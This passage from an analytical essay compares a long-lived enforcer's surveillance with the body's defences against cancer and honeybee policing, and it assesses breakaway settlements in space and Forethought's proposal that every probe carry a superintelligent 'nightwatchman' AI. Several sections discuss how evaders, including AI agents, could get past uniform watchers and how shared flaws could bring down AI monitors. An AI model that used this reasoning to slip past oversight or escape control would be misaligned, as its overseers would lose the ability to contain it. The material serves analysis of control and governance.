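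The body has several layers of defence against cancer. Inside each cell, a protein called p53 responds to damaged DNA by stopping the cell from dividing or making it destroy itself. The immune system checks cells from outside. Most cells display fragments of the proteins they are making, and immune cells called T cells kill cells that display abnormal fragments. Some tumour cells escape T cells by displaying fewer fragments, but other immune cells, called natural killer cells, attack cells that display too few.

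Like the enforcer in the smuggling example, the immune system changes what it has to catch, because it kills the abnormal cells it recognises and leaves the others to multiply. *Tumor-infiltrating lymphocytes and tumor-associated macrophages in cancer immunoediting* divides this process into three stages. In elimination, the immune system destroys abnormal cells. In equilibrium, it controls the survivors while they continue to change. In escape, resistant cells grow into a tumour.

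The immunologist Robert Schreiber and his colleagues demonstrated this selection in mice. They transplanted tumours into normal mice, which rejected about 40 per cent of those that had grown in mice without working T cells and none of those that had grown in other normal mice. Tumours that had grown without a full immune system were easier to recognise because nothing had removed their most recognisable cells.

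Surveillance is still well worth having, even though selection makes it less effective over time. *The Immune System in Cancer Pathogenesis* reports that mice with defective immune systems get more cancer.

Even so, about one person in five worldwide develops cancer, according to the World Health Organization's cancer agency, and in the United States the figure is about two in five. Measured per cell, this is still a very good record. A human body has roughly 30 trillion cells, so one cancer for every five people is one for every 150 trillion cells. This rate can't be compared with the one-in-a-trillion miss rate an enforcer might need, because the enforcer's rate is a share of actual plots, and nobody knows how many of those 150 trillion cells ever began to turn cancerous.

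### Why elephants are not full of tumours

Large animals do not seem to get far more cancer than small ones, although they would if every cell carried the same risk. The epidemiologist Richard Peto noticed this in the 1970s, and biologists call it Peto's paradox. Humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live more than 30 times as long, but the two species' risks of cancer are not very different.

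Vincze, Colchero and colleagues (2021), in *Cancer risk across mammals*, tested it with records of 110,148 zoo animals from 191 species. The risk of dying of cancer varied greatly between species but had almost nothing to do with their size. Cancer contributed to 57 per cent of recorded deaths among kowaris, small Australian marsupials, and to none among 47 other species. Many of those 47 had few records, and Vincze and colleagues think cancer would turn up in every mammal species with enough data. They found no cancer in 213 records for the Patagonian mara, a large rodent, but by the rule of three, that shows only that its risk is probably below 1.4 per cent.

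In a later study of land vertebrates, George Butler and colleagues found more cancer in larger species and concluded that there was no paradox. Simons (2025) replies in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale* that the increase is far too small to remove the paradox. The share of animals with cancer rose only from about 2.5 to 7 per cent while body mass increased roughly 3,000-fold.

Elephants' defences against cancer show how much policing can improve. In *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, Lynch (2025) compares elephants with their closest living relatives, rock hyraxes, which weigh less than four kilograms. About 4.5 per cent of each species get cancer. But an elephant weighs about 1,300 times as much and lives about three times as long, and in a simple model the risk rises in proportion to body mass and to the sixth power of lifespan.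 Under that model, elephants must be over a million times better than hyraxes at suppressing cancer to have the same rate.

Part of the explanation may be that elephants have about 20 copies of the gene for p53, whereas humans have one. Many of the extra copies are incomplete, but elephant cells with damaged DNA still destroy themselves unusually readily. Simons notes that other long-lived animals, such as bats, have evolved quite different defences.

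This is encouraging for an enforcer because it shows that policing can improve enormously as the number of potential defectors grows. But even that policing misses some defectors, since elephants still get cancer.

### Defectors that outlive their hosts

A cancer normally dies with its host, but tumour cells from one dog once passed to another during mating and kept growing. Their descendants now live in dogs all over the world. *Mitochondrial genetic diversity, selection and recombination in a canine transmissible cancer* puts the tumour's origin about 11,000 years ago, while *Between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea* puts it 4,000 to 8,500 years ago.

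The tumour has even replaced some of its own parts, taking in mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy, from its host dogs at least five times. A cancer also doesn't need a stable genome to last. *Centuries of genome instability and evolution in soft-shell clam* describes one that has spread between clams for more than 200 years while its genome continues to break and rearrange.

The dog tumour rarely kills a healthy adult. According to *Immunology of naturally transmissible tumours*, it usually grows for one to three months, then stops growing or shrinks. This helps the tumour spread, because a dog that survives can infect others. An enforcer could tolerate similar evaders, such as smugglers who depend on the economy it runs. It couldn't expect the same restraint from the apocalyptic residual, who don't depend on the world's survival.

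Honeybees police one another too. The queen normally lays nearly all the eggs, and workers remove most eggs laid by other workers. In 1990 beekeepers moved Cape honeybees from southern to northern South Africa, where a different subspecies lives. Cape workers can produce daughters without mating. Some entered the local bees' colonies, gave off a scent like a queen's and began to lay. Martin, Beekman and Wossler (2002) reported in *Parasitic Cape honeybee workers, Apis mellifera capensis, evade policing* that the hosts' policing failed to stop them. An invaded colony loses its queen and eventually dies.

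All the parasitic honeybees in the region descend from a single worker. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* (Neumann and Pirk, 2019) reports that they destroy thousands of colonies a year and have spread over about 275,000 square kilometres. The local colonies all used much the same checks, so one lineage that could pass them could invade any colony it reached. Similarly, if an enforcer used the same watchers everywhere, an evader that could get past one could get past them all.

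Bee colonies can adapt too. Neumann and Pirk put young parasites into four colonies, and later put in a second batch. The colonies got rid of an average of 19.7 per cent of the parasites a day the first time and 39.4 per cent the second time, when most were gone before they could lay. But the colonies caught more parasites partly by raising more false alarms, since daily losses among harmless newcomers of their own subspecies also rose, from 13.8 to 21.3 per cent.

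The parasites may also have been easy to learn to recognise because they are nearly identical. If evading bees or AI agents all copy one successful method, an enforcer who learns to recognise it could catch all of them.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Most cancers come after people have reproduced and raised their young, when natural selection for better defences is weak, so the human cancer rate is not the lowest that policing cells could achieve. In this respect, comparing surveillance to the body's defences against cancer understates how well an enforcer could do.

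It is too generous in another respect. Animals have lasted for hundreds of millions of years because there are many of them, though no single body has lasted nearly that long. Each new animal grows from a fertilised egg and normally starts without its parents' tumours. A world government is more like a single body that must never die of cancer. It could reset its AI systems to a tested state, much as each generation of animals starts again from an egg. But that would not remove evaders outside the system, just as the birth of a puppy does not cure other dogs of the transmissible tumour.

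Cancer also depends on mistakes in copying DNA. An enforcer could prevent nearly all copying mistakes in its own software. Finnveden and colleagues argue that digital error correction would remove most of the variation that evolution needs, leaving only differences that arise from AI systems' different experiences. This protects the enforcer's staff, but it doesn't stop people from having new ideas.

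Natural selection cannot plan. Extra genes for p53, a protein that suppresses tumors, spread among elephants only because animals without them left fewer offspring over many generations. An enforcer, by contrast, can study a single failure, work out the cause and update every watcher in the world. It also knows about every plot it has caught, while each plotter knows about only a few, and it can keep its methods secret.

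But its opponents can plan as well. Unlike a tumour, a plotter can study how surveillance works and test an idea before relying on it. Planning helps both sides adapt faster, and we can't tell from the comparison with cancer which side gains more.

### When improvements cancel out

If evaders match each improvement in detection with an equal improvement in evasion, both sides become more sophisticated but the enforcer's hazard stays the same. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen reported something similar in fossils. Within many groups of organisms, those that had existed for a long time were no less likely to die out than newer ones. He named his explanation after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Later researchers have disputed both the pattern and the explanation, but equal improvements still cancel out in any such race.

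To keep its hazard falling, the enforcer must improve faster than the evaders, but only slightly faster. The table starts from a hazard of 0.01 per cent a year and shows what happens if the enforcer gains slightly on the evaders, keeps level or falls slightly behind.

| Change in the hazard | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
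| Falls by 0.1% of its value each year | 94% | 90% | 90% |
| Stays the same | 90% | 37% | practically 0 |
| Rises by 0.1% of its value each year | 84% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

An enforcer that gained on the evaders at this rate would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting forever. One that fell behind at the same rate would probably lose control within about 2,100 years. But all three would probably survive their first thousand years, and nobody could tell from that record which would last.

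These rates are also averages, so an enforcer that is usually ahead may still fall behind at times. If evaders found a new method once a century, and each had a 10 per cent chance of succeeding before the enforcer responded, the enforcer would have only about a 35 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years, even if it were perfectly safe the rest of the time.

The race might end if there were nothing left to invent. Finnveden and colleagues point out that new technologies would stop disturbing society once it had discovered all the important ones. The enforcer could then block a fixed list of evasion methods one by one, and its hazard would fall each time. If it could block them all, it would have won. But if there were even one it could not block, the hazard would stop falling, and the chance that someone had evaded it would keep growing over time.

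## Detecting breakaway settlements in space

An enforcer that overlooks a secret laboratory on Earth can still raid it once somebody finds it. But if a group leaves the solar system unseen, the enforcer may not find out until the group's descendants control another star system and have their own factories and weapons. Secession is the hardest defection to undo because the secessionists can grow stronger in a place that takes the enforcer decades or centuries to reach.

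The enforcer can try to catch breakaway settlers as they leave or find them after they have settled. Nobody has yet settled another star system, so we can judge the enforcer's chances only from physics and guesses about future technology.

### Seeing a launch

Secessionists could found a settlement without sending a ship full of people. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) imagines "seeds" that could be as small as a grain of pollen or as large as a battleship. Each seed carries enough equipment and information to turn raw materials at its destination into mines, factories and eventually more seeds. Its inhabitants could travel inside it as data or follow later as a signal.

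A one-kilogram seed moving at half the speed of light has about 1.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules of kinetic energy, equivalent to 3.3 megatons of TNT. The world's power stations take a little over an hour to generate that much electricity. A launcher that accelerated the seed in ten minutes would need at least 23 terawatts, more than humanity's average total power consumption.

Nobody could hide such a launch today, but it would be less conspicuous in a civilisation that had spread through the solar system. If that civilisation captured a billionth of the Sun's light, it would have about 17,000 times as much power as the launcher uses, and the enforcer would have to pick out the launcher from many other large machines. Slower launches need far less energy.

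| Speed | Energy per kilogram, as TNT | Time to the nearest star | Time to travel 100 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 km per second (the Voyager 1 space probe) | 35 kilograms | 75,000 years | 1.8 million years |
| 0.1% of light speed | 11 tons | 4,200 years | 100,000 years |
| 1% of light speed | 1.1 kilotons | 420 years | 10,000 years |
| 10% of light speed | 108 kilotons | 42 years | 1,000 years |
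| 50% of light speed | 3.3 megatons | 8.5 years | 200 years |

At Voyager's speed, a kilogram has about as much kinetic energy as the chemical energy in four litres of petrol. The enforcer might mistake a departure at that speed for ordinary traffic to the outer planets, and once the engine stopped, a small, cold seed would be almost impossible to see.

But the enforcer doesn't have to find a slow seed if it can reach the destination first. If a seed travels at 1 per cent of light speed to a star 100 light-years away, the enforcer's probes, at half the speed of light, could leave 9,000 years later and still arrive first. Slow seeds are the hardest launches to see, but they are also the easiest to overtake if the enforcer is willing to settle other stars and guard them.

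Secessionists could also prepare far from Earth. In a blog post quoted by Jordan Stone (2025) in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Hanson estimated that about 100 billion comets orbit the Sun, which he thought was few enough for hostile powers to map and track. If a million telescopes divided the comets between them and spent a minute on each, they could survey them all in about ten weeks.

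### Two hundred years to respond

A seed that escapes notice at launch still has to slow down when it arrives. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in an essay on war between galaxies, argues that braking would give an invasion fleet away because its exhaust would point towards its target like a beacon, possibly for thousands of years. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes him as saying that a magnetic sail, which brakes by drag, would also radiate heat in all directions.

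This is a good argument about fleets, but a one-kilogram seed would be much fainter. Suppose it took ten years to stop from half the speed of light and turned all its kinetic energy into visible light. From 100 light-years away, a telescope with a mirror of one square kilometre would collect about 300 of its photons a year, and these would have to be distinguished from the glare of the star it was approaching.

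Even if the enforcer could detect a landing 100 light-years away, the news would take 100 years to arrive, and a force travelling at nearly the speed of light would need about another 100 years to get there. A colony that doubled in size every ten years would have grown about a millionfold in those 200 years. At ten light-years, the total delay would be about 20 years, and the colony would only have quadrupled.

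A one-kilogram seed that had grown a millionfold would weigh 1,000 tonnes, and a well-armed force might still destroy it. But if the enforcer could not see the colony until it reached that weight, the colony would grow another millionfold, to a billion tonnes, before the force arrived. The colony might also grow much faster, since Hanson suggests that the human economy could start to double every two weeks within this century. Even at one doubling a year, if it never ran short of materials, the seed would outweigh the Earth after 83 years, before news of its landing had travelled 100 light-years.

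The colony may also have launched seeds of its own by then. In a 1998 email exchange with Wei Dai, Hanson pointed out that new seeds would have been flying to unknown destinations for years by the time an enforcer detected a violation and arrived in force. He added that if settlers were already expanding as fast as they could sustain, the resources needed to catch anyone who got ahead would grow roughly exponentially with the size of the lead.

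A single seed is easier to chase if the enforcer acts quickly. Suppose the seed travels at half the speed of light and the pursuer at 90 per cent. If the pursuer left one year after the seed, it would catch up about 1.1 light-years from home. If it left ten years after, it would catch up at about 11 light-years, and the seed could already have landed at the nearest star. The pursuer would also need more than eight times as much energy per kilogram as the seed, and it would have to find a dark object in empty space.

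Stone is more hopeful about early missions, because a settlement ship launched in the next few decades would be slow and later, faster ships could probably overtake it. He also doubts that the first settlers would hurry on to the next star. Hanson agrees that richer and more advanced forces could overrun early breakaways, but only while the economy near Earth is growing or innovating rapidly. An enforcer that chose stagnation to keep its AI loyal would lose this advantage.

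### Settling everything first

*AGI and Lock-in* proposes a different answer, in which the dominant institution settles all reachable space first and leaves secessionists nowhere to go. Distant colonies could not wait for orders from Earth, so each expedition would carry an exact copy of the institution's values, protected by error correction, and its own AI systems to enforce them. After a long separation, colonies might develop different procedures, but Finnveden and colleagues suggest that they could settle such differences by rules agreed before they left. If the institution only wanted to outlive the Earth, it could occupy a few nearby systems and keep in touch with delays of a few years.

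Occupying every star system in the Milky Way would take much longer. The farthest stars are roughly 75,000 light-years away, so even at half the speed of light the institution would need about 150,000 years to reach them. Until then, there would be empty systems beyond its frontier.

An expanding civilisation might also meet an alien one. Finnveden and colleagues cite modelling that puts the first sight of an alien civilisation billions of years away, so they don't expect such a meeting to end lock-in within a few million years. Assadi credits Finnveden with the point that competition becomes a problem again whenever civilisations from different planets meet.

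### Hanson's race to the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) describes what could happen if nobody polices expansion into space. He assumes that colonists have varied values, each colony decides for itself, and whoever reaches an empty star system first keeps it.

Suppose a colony launches 1,000 seeds and one in 100 survives, so it founds ten new colonies. Some colonists could leave earlier, when they had the resources for only 100 seeds, and still expect to found one. Their descendants would pull ahead of everyone else's. Colonies at the front would therefore keep launching sooner with fewer seeds until, on average, only one seed from each survived, and colonists who spent their resources on anything else would fall behind.

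Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. At the front, selection leaves only the colonists who live this way, whatever any of them want.

In 2008 he claimed only a 5 per cent or greater chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants. The alternative he described was a strong central government that lasts a million years while every colonist works to stop neighbours, descendants and even future selves from changing. Finnveden and colleagues propose a similar arrangement. Policing has to begin before the race starts, because once enough different colonists are moving away fast enough, threats from the centre no longer affect them.

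Selection also needs many generations. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, contrasts Hanson's short journeys with a plan for long-range settlement in only a few generations. Crossing 75,000 light-years in ten-light-year hops would take 7,500 generations, and each could change. If an enforcer sent most of its probes directly from home, selection would have far fewer generations to act on.

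Policing settlers would not have to slow them down. In a 2012 post on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, considered a race between a civilisation that wants happy people and one that wants only to expand. His answer, given in the title, was that spreading happiness seems "little harder than just spreading". Settlers with other goals can claim a system as quickly as anyone else and pursue those goals afterwards.

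Small differences in speed would still matter over such distances. If the policed frontier advanced at 50 per cent of light speed and a breakaway group at 51 per cent, the group could make up a 1,000-year head start in about 51,000 years. It would need somewhere to refuel, though, and every system behind the frontier would already have an owner. Breakaways would therefore be most dangerous if they began near the frontier, with empty systems ahead of them.

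### An enforcer on every probe

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) argues that punishment from a distance would fail, because neighbouring galaxies might take millions of years to learn of a crime and would have little reason to act on it. It therefore proposes local policing, in which every probe that left the solar system would have to carry a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman, which would remain more powerful than anything else in the colony.

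The nightwatchman AI would monitor large factories and any new superintelligent AI, and would require every departing probe to carry a copy of the nightwatchman. It would stop people from seizing other systems' resources, destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale, and otherwise leave them to govern themselves. These rules are much narrower than those an institution following *AGI and Lock-in* might impose, but enforcing them would still require extensive surveillance. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only these rules.

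Forethought asks for 100 per cent reliability. It admits that nobody can achieve this today, but hopes that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software may make it possible. Even tiny risks of failure add up across many systems and years. If each of 100 billion policed systems had a one-in-a-trillion chance of failing each year, one would fail about every ten years. For a 99 per cent chance of no failures in a million years, each system's yearly risk could be no more than one in 10<sup>19</sup>, which is ten million times lower.

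That calculation assumes independent failures, but nightwatchmen with the same design would share its flaws. Forethought suggests using different designs, but notes that adding designs makes it more likely that at least one is flawed. Suppose each design had a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw. Using a single design would carry a 1 per cent chance of losing all 100 billion systems, while using 100 designs, each in a billion systems, would carry a 63 per cent chance of losing at least a billion. An enforcer should prefer 100 designs only if the remaining systems could contain the ones that failed.

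### Containing a rogue system

Physics probably makes containment easier if the rogue has to fight its way out. In a 2026 video for the advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin explains Millidge's argument that defenders have the advantage in a war between galaxies. Lasers arrive without warning, but they can't follow habitats that move unpredictably. Projectiles can steer, but a defender can push them off course with much less energy than it took to launch them. Invading ships have to brake in full view of a defender with all its industry nearby.

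Millidge considers two galaxies 2.5 million light-years apart, whose civilisations have both reached the limits of technology. Neighbouring stars are often only about five light-years apart, so attackers would have much more recent information and defenders much less warning. But Hanson also expects even moderately developed systems to repel invaders using few resources, though attackers might have the resources to build long-range weapons that destroy a system.

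The same defensive advantage would also protect a breakaway settlement. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* observes that if star systems are easy enough to defend, their first owners could in principle hold them indefinitely. An enforcer might be able to confine a breakaway system but never retake it.

A civilisation of 100 billion star systems could tolerate losing one every ten years for a long time. It would lose 100,000 in a million years, or one in a million. It would have lost about 14 per cent after 150 billion years and 63 per cent after a trillion. A rogue settlement near the frontier is a greater threat because it could expand into empty space unless its neighbours claimed that space first.

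Containment fails completely if one system can destroy the rest. Stone's main example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which a violent enough event tips space into a more stable state. A bubble of destruction would then expand at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming. He guesses there is a 50 per cent chance that vacuum decay is possible. In 2025 he also expected attackers to win ordinary wars in space eventually, but in *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026) he wrote that fundamental physics points towards an advantage for defenders.

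Stone concludes that, without extraordinary governance, so many independent systems would make a galaxy-wide catastrophe practically certain. This follows if a weapon capable of causing one is possible and each system has some lasting chance of using it. If physics rules out such a weapon, no number of rogue systems could use one. One reader replied that superintelligent AI would exist before any interstellar civilisation and could govern it from the start. Stone answered that the first mission might leave before that AI existed.

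A nightwatchman would also have to recognise weapons that nobody knew about when it left. Forethought proposes that legitimate authorities send updates, for example after a vote or when somebody discovers a new danger. In a galaxy-wide vote run from Earth, the question, the ballots and the result would each take up to 75,000 years to arrive, or 225,000 years in all. A warning could go out at once, but it would take 1,000 years to reach a colony 1,000 light-years away, and somebody there might make the same discovery before the warning arrived.
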